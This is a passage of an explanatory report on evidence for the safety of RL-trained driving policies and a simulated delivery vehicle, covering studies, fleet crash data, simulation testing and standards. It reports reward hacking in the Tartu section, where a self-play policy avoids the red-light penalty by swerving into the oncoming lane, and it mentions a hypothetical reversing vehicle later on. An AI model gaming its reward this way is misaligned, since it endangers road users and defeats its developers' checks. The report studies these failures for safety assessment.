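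The challenge is also becoming even less like navigating a crowd. The organisers introduced moving obstacles in 2025 but left them out in 2026 for logistical reasons. They plan to use only fixed obstacles for the foreseeable future because few teams design for moving ones. In the 2026 finals, only Team Robo had built its system to avoid moving obstacles.

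## Driverless cars: evidence from simulation and road miles

Robots in crowds have made too few runs to show that collisions are rare. Driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles, enough to compare them with human drivers for most kinds of crash. But the companies that run them disclose little about how the software was trained, so a fleet's safety record doesn't show how safe RL-trained driving software is.

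### What developers disclose about RL

A few research policies have learned to drive almost entirely through RL. The commercial developers that mention RL describe it as one of several training stages.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a training loop in which the driving software receives rewards or penalties in simulation, while a second AI system, the Critic, evaluates its driving. The software also learns from improved versions of events that the Critic has flagged on the road. Large "teacher" networks train smaller "student" networks fast enough to run in the car. Waymo doesn't say how much of the car's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning.

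A separate layer in Waymo's cars checks each planned path, much like the safety filters on ships. Unlike those filters, the layer is based on AI, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists RL among its techniques. Waymo says the layer enforces hard limits from physics and traffic law, but gives no failure rate for it.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, requires a driver who watches the road and can take over. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier for European regulators, describes a neural network that imitates good human driving. The 2026 release notes for version 14.3, reproduced by Electrek, mention an upgrade to "the Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" of training. Together, these documents suggest that Tesla trains the network by imitation and then by RL, in unknown proportions.

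NVIDIA supplies tools for the same sequence. Its AlpaGym software uses RL to improve an existing driving model in simulation, where the model's actions affect what happens next. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model, trained in several stages to understand scenes, choose movements and reason about them. The British company Wayve started with RL. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* recounts an early demonstration in which a car learned to drive in a day while a safety driver corrected it. The demonstration doesn't establish what part RL plays in Wayve's current product.

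### Imitation with a safety reward

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, measured what RL adds to a policy that copies human drivers. Most of the team worked at Waymo. They used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes, with 6.4 million scenes for training and 10,000 for the main test. The policy learned to maximise

E[Σ γᵗrₜ] + λ E[log π(a | s)]

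The first term is the expected return. The second term rises when the policy gives a higher probability to the human driver's action, and λ sets its weight. Both terms guide the policy in scenes that are common in the recordings, but the reward has more influence in unusual situations, where there is little to imitate.

Because the car's ordinary driving skills came from imitation, the reward could be very simple. It is zero while the car stays at least 1 m from other vehicles and from the edge of the road. A gap of 0.4 m to another vehicle lowers the reward by 0.6 points, and touching the road edge lowers it by 1 point. The reward has no term for traffic rules.

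The team also trained a classifier to find difficult scenes by predicting whether an existing Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash in them. All methods worked best when trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. The table gives the share of test scenes in which each policy then hit something or left the road.

| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All scenes | Progress compared with human |
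|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple imitation | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in simulation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination failed 38% less often than the best imitation method, but on the full test set its failure rate was slightly higher. It also covered 12% less distance than the human drivers, and a slower car meets fewer hazards in ten seconds. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a large loss of safety.

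The other vehicles and pedestrians replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so if the policy slowed where the human had not, the car behind might drive into it. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures from each of two methods. Collisions of this kind accounted for 15 of the combined policy's 40 failures and 6 of the 40 for imitation in simulation. Real drivers would have avoided some of these collisions, but this simulator can't show how many.

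Even the combined policy failed about once every six minutes of simulated driving across all scenes. It was a research policy with no fallback, and the team didn't test it on a road. The experiment supports adding RL to imitation for difficult situations, but it provides little evidence about the safety of Waymo's cars.

### Gigaflow: learning to drive among copies of itself

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a driving policy without human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, places up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated town. The same policy controls all of them, so it learns by interacting with copies of itself, a method called self-play.

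Each road user receives rewards for reaching its goals and staying in its lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh movements. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary at random, so one driver may have little incentive to stop at red lights while another avoids every risk. Drivers can't observe each other's weights, so the policy has to cope with drivers whose intentions are unknown.

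The network has six million parameters. It trained with PPO in 38,400 simulated worlds at once and covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. At the paper's figure of less than $5 per million km, the run cost under $8,000. Most driving is uneventful and the policy learns little from it, so the program discarded up to 80% of the experience and kept the moments when an action turned out better or worse than expected.

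The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three public driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On Waymax, which uses scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In 78, the car was already overlapping something when the scene began, and in 104 the benchmark's traffic caused the crash, for example by swerving into the car.

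Gigaflow's most quoted result is an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. For comparison, the paper gives 829,000 km between police-reported crashes for US drivers. But the 3 million km were driven in Gigaflow's own simulator, with less random disturbance and more frequent decisions than in training. The researchers also set every road user to put safety first, so the test measures how well cautious copies of one policy avoid incidents with each other.

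Waymax gives some idea of how much these conditions matter. Its scenes last at least eight seconds, so the five avoidable collisions occurred in roughly 100 to 170 hours of driving. The two rates differ by a factor of thousands, though they aren't directly comparable because the Waymax scenes were busier than average and included sensor errors. *SPACeR* (2025) points out that policies trained through self-play can also drift away from human habits and then fail to coordinate with people.

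The policy never drove a real car. It received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, with some noise added, instead of detecting them in camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that transfer to real vehicles and realistic perception both still have to be worked out.

#### An attempt to repeat it in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) have started on the first of these problems. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they trained similar policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on a real car. On the main test routes of the CARLA simulator, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. This comparison does not test self-play fairly, because their networks were about a tenth of the size and were trained on far less experience, none of it on CARLA's maps.

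The most useful finding for safety is that the policy learned to avoid the penalty for running red lights without stopping. The training program represented each light as a line across the incoming lane and penalised a car for crossing it on red, so the policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around the end of the line. This reward hacking accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. In most of the others, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red, which CARLA counted as a violation but the training reward did not.

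The researchers gave no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because most stop lines in Tartu mean "give way". As a result, the policy learned to yield only when yielding increased its reward. Of 117 violations, 62% happened when no other vehicle required the car to stop, but 14% were dangerous.

The policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a different simulator from the one they were trained in, unless training had varied the strength of the steering and acceleration by up to 10% either way. Moving a policy to a real car without testing would be riskier still.

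### How many miles would prove the case

Simulated records depend on the simulator, so the obvious alternative is to count real miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how many a developer would need. They applied the rule of three, with miles in place of runs. If fatalities happen independently at a rate F per mile, the number of fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence is

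n = −ln(0.05) / F

The calculation uses a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the required distance is n = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

A single fatality raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate the fatality rate within 20%, rather than only show that it is below a limit, a team would need to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before a car goes on sale.

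Injury rates are easier to measure than death rates because injuries are more common. In testimony to lawmakers, RAND put the US injury rate for 2015 at 78 per 100 million miles. By the same formula, a fleet could show that its rate is lower by driving 3.8 million miles without an injury. Road data can therefore answer questions about injuries much sooner than questions about deaths.

### What the fleets have recorded

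By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The calculation assumes no fatalities, but that condition has not held if crashes count regardless of fault. In January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo vehicle, and killed a person in another car. The calculation's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is also a national average that includes fast rural roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

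The company compares its crash rates with those of local human drivers instead.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Crash rates for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates toward the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.

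The comparison also depends on whether researchers count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Dividing human crashes by total mileage would therefore make human drivers look about twice as safe as they are. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, applied this method to Waymo's first 56.7 million miles.

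The serious-injury result is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small count, but its 95% upper limit is about nine, which would still be a reduction of about 85%. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo vehicles were in 88 that caused injury, about half as many as human drivers would have had, while the reduction at intersections was 96%.

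#### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, the reduction in all crashes was only 35%. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

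The main difficulty was that people report only about half of all crashes, while Waymo has to report even scrapes. The researchers therefore judged which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Across all companies, they kept 22% of the 736 public-road crashes that happened with the automation switched on. The headline figure is sensitive to this judgement. It compares 64 driverless Waymo crashes with about 200 expected from human drivers, and counting twice as many Waymo crashes would give a reduction of 36%. The injury figure should be more robust, because it is easier to judge whether a driver would have reported a crash that injured someone than one that caused minor damage.

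#### Objections to the comparison

The most common objection is that "human drivers" include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring the change from present conditions, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims than for recent car models. That comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for drunk or tired drivers.

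The human and Waymo data differ in other ways, but none of the adjustments discussed here comes close to removing Waymo's advantage. Late-night driving is more dangerous, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data don't include it. Waymo also raises the human injury rate because, by a national estimate, 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%.

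Software updates are harder to assess because the 271.3 million miles combine many releases and, as with any retrained network, evidence for an old version does not automatically carry over to a new one. At Waymo's average rates, a release that drove 10 million miles would have about seven injury crashes, so a doubling might be noticeable. It would have only 0.1 serious-injury crashes, and a release ten times as dangerous in that respect would probably have one or none. Waymo therefore doesn't use crash rates to approve releases. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before major changes, with the road record serving as a later check.

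The company says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. Its record is good evidence that the whole service causes fewer injuries than the driving it replaces. That service includes lidar, detailed maps, the checking layer and staff who answer queries from the cars, so the record can't show how safe the learned policy would be without them.

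#### Tesla and the missing denominators

IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Tesla publishes mileage for FSD, more than 6.5 billion miles, but a human was supervising on those miles. Its dossier reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and Tesla acknowledges that its comparison doesn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or difficult manoeuvres. If a driver takes over before a difficult junction, the risk at that junction counts as a risk of manual driving.

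Tesla also runs taxis with nobody supervising. Its head of AI said in July 2026 that these taxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with an impeccable safety record, according to IT之家's *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026). At the human injury rate in Waymo's table, ordinary drivers would average about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance, with roughly a 24% chance of having none. In November, Tesla advertised a 25-fold drop in critical interventions for FSD version 15 but didn't give the earlier rate, as Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*.

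### The stopped school buses

A low crash rate can also hide dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, since children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. The school district in Austin then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since August.

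Waymo updated the software in November and filed a recall in December that covered 3,067 vehicles. For a fleet like this, a recall means a software update. The district reported more illegal passes after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

A bystander's video and school bus cameras brought the problem to public attention, even though Waymo has an automated Critic that reviews its driving. None of the 19 passes involved a collision, so none would appear in the crash table above. The update reached the whole fleet quickly, an advantage over human drivers, who can't all be corrected at once. But the later passes show that the tests before its release had not established that it worked.

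Checking this repair on the road would not have taken long. Nineteen passes in about three months is roughly 1.5 a week. If that rate had continued, there would have been only a 5% chance of two weeks without a pass. Showing that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that would have taken about 20 weeks without a pass, and children would still have been exposed to the risk during that time. Simulated buses, with different lights, angles and blocked views, are better for most of this checking.

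### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Waymo runs tens of billions of simulated miles, but most random traffic is uneventful, so developers steer simulations towards difficult situations. Müller and colleagues, for example, used a search for difficult ship encounters in training. Adaptive stress testing also estimates how likely each failure is.

In this method, RL trains the surroundings instead of the car. At each step, an adversary chooses disturbances x, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a distance measurement. It earns a reward for causing a failure and pays a penalty for choosing improbable disturbances. It is looking for the sequence that

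maximises Σ log p(xₜ), provided the car fails

Suppose two sequences both end with the car hitting a pedestrian. In the first, the pedestrian makes a single sudden movement three standard deviations from the average, and in the second, two movements of 1.5 standard deviations each. If the movements follow a normal distribution, the log-probabilities are −½ × 3² = −4.5 and −½ × (1.5² + 1.5²) = −2.25, apart from constants that cancel. The second sequence is e^2.25, or about 9.5, times as likely, so engineers should probably fix it first.

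Researchers first used adaptive stress testing on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and in 2018 Koren and colleagues applied it to a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing. The method finds likely failures but doesn't calculate how often the car fails overall. If it finds none, a poor search may have missed them.

#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a failure rate by making dangerous events more common in simulation and then giving results from those events less weight to compensate. Suppose the car ahead brakes violently in one run out of 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 20% of those runs and in no others. The true crash probability is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 2 in 100,000. In 1,000 ordinary runs, an engineer would almost certainly see no crash.

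Now let the car ahead brake violently in half of the runs. Each of those runs gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, the real probability of the event divided by its simulated probability. In 1,000 runs there will be about 100 crashes, so the estimate is

100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002

which is the right answer, with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary simulation would need more than 5 million runs to be as precise.

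The reduction in runs depends on the engineer having guessed correctly which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes in one ordinary run out of 100,000, perhaps because of a shadow, so that the true rate is 3 in 100,000. With only 500 ordinary runs in the sample, there is a 99.5% chance that the engineer never sees this kind of crash and reports a rate one-third too low. The weights also cannot correct a wrong assumption about how often people brake violently. If people do so twice as often as the engineer assumes, the real crash rate from braking is twice the estimate.

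#### Training hostile traffic

A crash may need several vehicles to make unusual movements over many seconds, and nobody can list the dangerous combinations by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to find these combinations. Ordinary RL struggles with this task because nearly every moment of driving is irrelevant to a crash. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so the network learned only from moments when a manoeuvre could affect whether a crash happened.

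The trained traffic mostly drives normally but occasionally cuts in or brakes at a bad moment for the tested car. The program tracks how much more often this happens than it would with real drivers, and weights the crashes to correct for the difference. Feng and colleagues report that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks while the system fed it simulated traffic, so the test included the car's physical steering and brakes.

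This is probably the most promising way around Kalra and Paddock's mileage problem, but the estimate can be no more accurate than the model of normal driving used to set the weights. The simulated sensor data must also be realistic. Waymo (2026) introduced a generative model that creates camera and lidar data for scenes such as a vehicle driving the wrong way. A competitor, Waabi, claims a 99.7% realism score, based on how closely a robotaxi's driving in simulation matches its driving in the real world. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waabi's chief executive argues that developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before anyone relies on it. That is right, but a high average score might not reflect the rare scenes in which a mismatch would matter most.

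### What the standards and UN rules require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses hazards like the one in the school-bus case, which arise when a system works as built but its design or perception is inadequate for the situation. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk from those they know about, and argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Rare-event simulation and road monitoring can both supply evidence. The standard applies to both learned and hand-written software and does not set a universal limit on crash rates.

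ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and has to review after three years. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for each AI component, manage the data used to build and test the component, analyse its likely errors and monitor it in service. For a policy trained by self-play, the simulator and the reward produce the training data, so they should get the same scrutiny as a collection of labelled images. The Tartu policy's detour around red lights came from a flaw in the simulator and reward.

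UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products whose third edition dates from 2023, is organised around the safety case. The developer must argue that the vehicle, including its machine-learning components, is acceptably safe, and an independent assessor checks the argument. The developer must also choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption after deployment. Counting illegal passes of school buses would be suitable, since it can reveal a problem before any child is hurt. The standard doesn't prescribe a type of algorithm or a number of test miles. All three documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

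UN regulations are different, because many countries use them to decide which vehicles manufacturers may sell. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision. It specifies results rather than software. For example, if another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

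where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. For a car travelling 20 km/h faster than the vehicle that cuts in, the limit is about 0.8 s. A learned policy can meet such a rule like any other controller, though a manufacturer can test only a sample of cut-ins.

Regulation 171 covers systems that a driver supervises. Tesla argues in its dossier that FSD doesn't fit the regulation, because the network chooses paths by "continuous probabilistic optimization" while the rules were written for deterministic systems. It asks for exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, including permission to corner harder than the regulation allows and sometimes to exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic. Only part of this mismatch comes from machine learning. A cornering limit can apply to any car, and a conventional controller could enforce it on a learned policy's output.

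A broader UN regulation for fully automated driving would require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and reporting from vehicles in use. The UN's working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent forum for a vote in June. UN regulations take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one was not yet in force at the start of December 2026.

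## A simulated delivery vehicle: a safety case built stage by stage

UL 4600 requires a safety case for a driverless car, but it does not say how to argue that an RL policy is safe enough. The developer needs that argument before the vehicle goes into use, so it cannot rely on a fleet's crash record. In July 2025, Imrie and colleagues at the University of York in England published a worked example in which a small simulated delivery vehicle fails its own tests.

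Their method, AMLAS-RL, adapts the AMLAS guidance, which Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for networks trained on a fixed set of labelled examples. Both methods have six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a standard argument pattern with the evidence it produced. The completed patterns form the safety case for the learned component. If a stage fails, the team goes back to an earlier one.

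### Stages 1 and 2: three requirements

The vehicle has two driven wheels and carries goods to a goal. Its surroundings contain eight unsafe zones, which could damage the goods, and one obstacle, which ends the mission if the vehicle hits it. All the positions are random. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep whatever it does, so the energy supply acts as a time limit.

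In stage 1, the team works out what the policy must do for the whole system to be safe. Imrie and colleagues used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts go through each function and ask what would happen if it came late, too strongly or not at all. They concluded that about 20 timesteps in unsafe zones over a mission could put the goods at substantial risk. Collisions also endanger people indirectly, because operators have to retrieve a damaged vehicle. The team set three safety requirements (SR):

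- SR1: the vehicle reaches the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions.
- SR2: it spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones.
- SR3: it hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

These thresholds are illustrative and far too lax for work near people. A robot making 12 deliveries an hour could satisfy SR3 and still hit something 1.2 times an hour. That is over a million times the highest rate of dangerous failures that PL d allows, although hitting a fixed obstacle is not the same as failing to stop for a person.

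Stage 2 normally translates such requirements into terms that a machine-learning engineer can test. Here the policy controls the whole vehicle, so the requirements carried over unchanged. The team's only addition was to mark SR2 and SR3 as likely to conflict with reaching the goal, since the quickest route may cross a zone or pass close to the obstacle.

### Stage 3: plans in place of a dataset

In supervised learning, the examples exist before training starts. Stage 3 of the original AMLAS therefore produces three datasets, one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification. RL has no such datasets, because the policy's actions determine which situations it meets. For instance, a vehicle that learns early to stay away from the obstacle collects few examples of driving beside it. Imrie and colleagues replace each dataset with a plan for generating experience.

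| Plan | Who uses it | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | 500 episodes in random layouts, each ending at the goal, in a collision or after 500 timesteps |
| Internal test | Developers | 1,000 missions in random layouts |
| Verification | A separate team | 500 random missions, 250 that start 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle, and 5,000 for building a mathematical model |

The developers cannot see the verification plan while they work, so they cannot tune the policy to pass it.

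AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and AMLAS-RL applies the same four properties to the simulator and the plans. The simulated sensors must resemble the real ones (relevance), and the physics must be right (accuracy). Training must revisit important situations often enough (balance), and the layouts must cover the operating domain (completeness).

Imrie and colleagues say that their simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, which is true only because the vehicle has no physical counterpart. For a real robot, this claim would be among the hardest to support. The four-legged robot in *EIDA*, for example, hit obstacles in 16 of 20 runs.

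### Stage 4: training the policy

The policy receives 48 distances, 16 each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle, and outputs a speed for each wheel. The developers trained it with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which, like PPO, uses an actor, μ(s), and a critic. Here the critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate towards

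r + γQ(s′, μ(s′))

which is the reward just earned plus the discounted value of the actor's next choice. Training then adjusts the actor to increase Q(s, μ(s)). If the critic's estimate rises when the left wheel turns slightly faster, for example, the actor's output for that wheel goes up a little. The finished policy is deterministic.

The paper prints the reward for each timestep as

R = β(Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) − c

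where D is the distance to the goal and β is a scaling factor. The cost c is −0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision. Subtracting a negative number adds to the reward, so the printed formula would reward the vehicle for crashing. The low collision rate suggests that the program itself had the sign right, but a reviewer would need to check the code.

Even with the sign corrected, the reward matches the three requirements only loosely. The penalty for one collision equals that for 100 timesteps in an unsafe zone, which is five times the SR2 limit. The reward also leaves out energy, and the policy has no input for how much remains. There is no bonus for reaching the goal. Apart from discounting, the progress terms add up to β × (starting distance − final distance), so a vehicle that stops just short of the goal receives almost as much reward as one that reaches it.

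In the internal test, the vehicle reached the goal in 60.2% of missions, collided in 7.56% and averaged 15.94 timesteps in unsafe zones. The collision figure cannot be exact, since 7.56% of 1,000 missions is 75.6. Successful missions ended with an average of 161 units of energy left, so they took about 89 timesteps. All three results were within the limits, and the developers passed the policy on.

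### Stage 5: the vehicle fails

| | Requirement | 500 random missions | 250 starts near the obstacle | Model built from 5,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in each mission | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally satisfies the requirements but fails to meet SR1 and SR2 when it starts near the obstacle. They send it back to stage 3 so that the teams can revise their plans. The random missions had not revealed the weakness because few of them started there.

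The table also omits the most common failure, running out of energy. Of the 500 random missions, 304 reached the goal and 27 ended in a collision. The other 169, about one in three, must have run out of energy, since that is the only other way a mission can end. Successful missions needed only 89 of the 250 timesteps on average, which suggests that many of these vehicles were stuck rather than slow, and on a real site someone would have to retrieve them.

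#### What the trials establish

For SR1, 304 successes in 500 trials give a 95% interval of roughly 56 to 65%, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. A policy with a true rate of 58% would do at least this well about one time in nine. If the observed rate stayed at 60.8%, the team would need about 10,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 60%, and the extra trials would be easy to run in simulation.

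The 57.6% result is equally weak evidence of failure, because its interval, about 51 to 64%, also includes 60%. The difference between the two test groups could be due to chance. But in a safety case the developer has to show that the requirement is met, and neither result is enough to show that for SR1.

The evidence for SR2 has a different flaw, because the requirement limits each mission to 20 timesteps but the team reports an average. As with the cost limits in constrained RL, an average below the limit can include individual missions far above it. The average of 23.48 near the obstacle proves that at least one mission there exceeded the limit, but the average of 15.51 elsewhere doesn't show that every mission stayed within it. Counting the missions that went over 20 timesteps would have shown whether they all met the requirement.

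SR3 has the best support. With 27 collisions in 500 random missions, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is about 7.4%, below 10%. However, 19 collisions in 250 missions near the obstacle give an upper limit of about 11%, so the team has not yet shown that the vehicle meets SR3 there.

#### A Markov chain checked with PRISM

The last column of the table comes from probabilistic model checking, in which software calculates the probability of an outcome from a mathematical model of the system. The verification team's model is a Markov chain, a list of states with the probability of moving from each state to every other. Unlike a Markov decision process, it includes no choice of actions, because the policy has already fixed them.

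Each state of the chain has four parts: the vehicle's situation (travelling, in an unsafe zone, crashed or arrived), its remaining energy, its distance from the obstacle and its distance from the unsafe zones. The team estimates the probabilities by counting. For example, if the vehicle passed through a state 400 times in the 5,000 missions and crashed on the next step four times, the estimated probability of crashing on the next step from that state is 1%.

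The model checker, a program called PRISM, then works out the chance P of eventually reaching the goal from each state s:

P(s) = Σ p(s, s′) P(s′)

Here p(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. P is 1 at the goal and 0 after a crash or when the energy runs out. Suppose that from one state the vehicle reaches the goal with probability 0.7, crashes with probability 0.1, and moves with probability 0.2 to a state where P is 0.5. Its chance of reaching the goal from the first state is then 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8.

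Engineers write the requirements for PRISM as formulas, and the printed formulas appear to contain an error. The paper defines situation 2 as a collision and situation 3 as arrival, but its formulas require a probability of at least 0.6 for situation 2 and at most 0.1 for situation 3. Read literally, they require the vehicle to crash in most missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the error is probably only in the text. A model checker tests the formula it is given, even if that formula is wrong, so someone has to review the actual input files.

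The formula for time in unsafe zones adds up the timesteps until situation 2, but in PRISM, an expected total of this kind is infinite if the vehicle might never reach that situation. Some missions never reach the goal and most never end in a crash, so the reported 17.52 must come from a different formula, presumably one that stops counting when the mission ends for any reason.

#### What the abstraction hides

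The model-checking result probably doesn't independently confirm the trials. Energy falls by one unit per timestep, so it tracks elapsed time. If the chain records energy exactly, the calculated chance of arriving equals the share of the 5,000 missions that arrived, because every probability in the chain was estimated from those same missions. The 60.4% would then be 3,020 successes in 5,000, with a 95% interval of 59.0 to 61.8%, which includes values below the requirement. PRISM's output doesn't include this uncertainty because PRISM treats the estimated probabilities as exact.

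A chain is more useful for questions about particular situations, such as the risk of a crash from a given state. Its answers then depend on what the state omits, which here includes the distance to the goal. Two vehicles with 20 units of energy and nothing nearby are in the same state even if one is almost at the goal and the other is on the far side of the map. If half the vehicles in that state are near the goal, and only those arrive, the chain gives every vehicle in the state a 50% chance of arriving.

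The state also doesn't record how long the vehicle has already spent in unsafe zones. Suppose half the vehicles spend 16 timesteps there early in the mission and another 16 later, while the rest never enter a zone. Half of the missions then break SR2. If the two groups pass through the same states between the visits, the chain gives every vehicle a 50% chance of the later visit, regardless of whether it made the earlier one, and so predicts that only a quarter of missions will reach 32 timesteps. The actual and predicted averages are both 16 timesteps, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

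Adding the distance to the goal and a count of time in unsafe zones would fix both problems, but the chain would then have many more states, with fewer observations from which to estimate each probability.

### Stage 6: deployment

The vehicle never reached stage 6, so the paper only describes what would happen there. The team would integrate the policy into the whole delivery system and test it in operational scenarios that include the tasks before and after the drive. The team would also log erroneous behaviour. For an RL policy, the log has to record sequences of states, because the action that causes a crash may come well before the crash.

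The team should look for reward hacking, among other things. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that earns a high reward but has learned always to drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. If the team used the log to trace crashes to particular actions, it could add a shield to block those actions. Adding a shield after training can lower the success rate, as the ship experiments showed, so the team would have to repeat the verification.

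### The argument and its defeaters

In a set of templates for the UK's defence research laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) present safety cases as claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it.

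The top claim in the York example is that the policy satisfies its safety requirements in the environment described. The claims beneath it look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The three requirements are the right ones | HAZOP and domain knowledge | Undercutting: no requirement mentions bystanders |
| The simulator represents the vehicle | The team's own description | Undercutting: there is no physical vehicle to compare it with |
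| SR1 holds | 304 successes in 500 missions | Undercutting: the true rate could be 56% |
| SR2 holds | Average of 15.51 timesteps | Rebutting: the average near the obstacle is 23.48 |
| SR3 holds | 27 collisions in 500 missions | Undercutting: the rate near the obstacle could be 11% |
| Model checking confirms the results | PRISM's output | Undercutting: the printed formulas are wrong, and the model reuses trial data |

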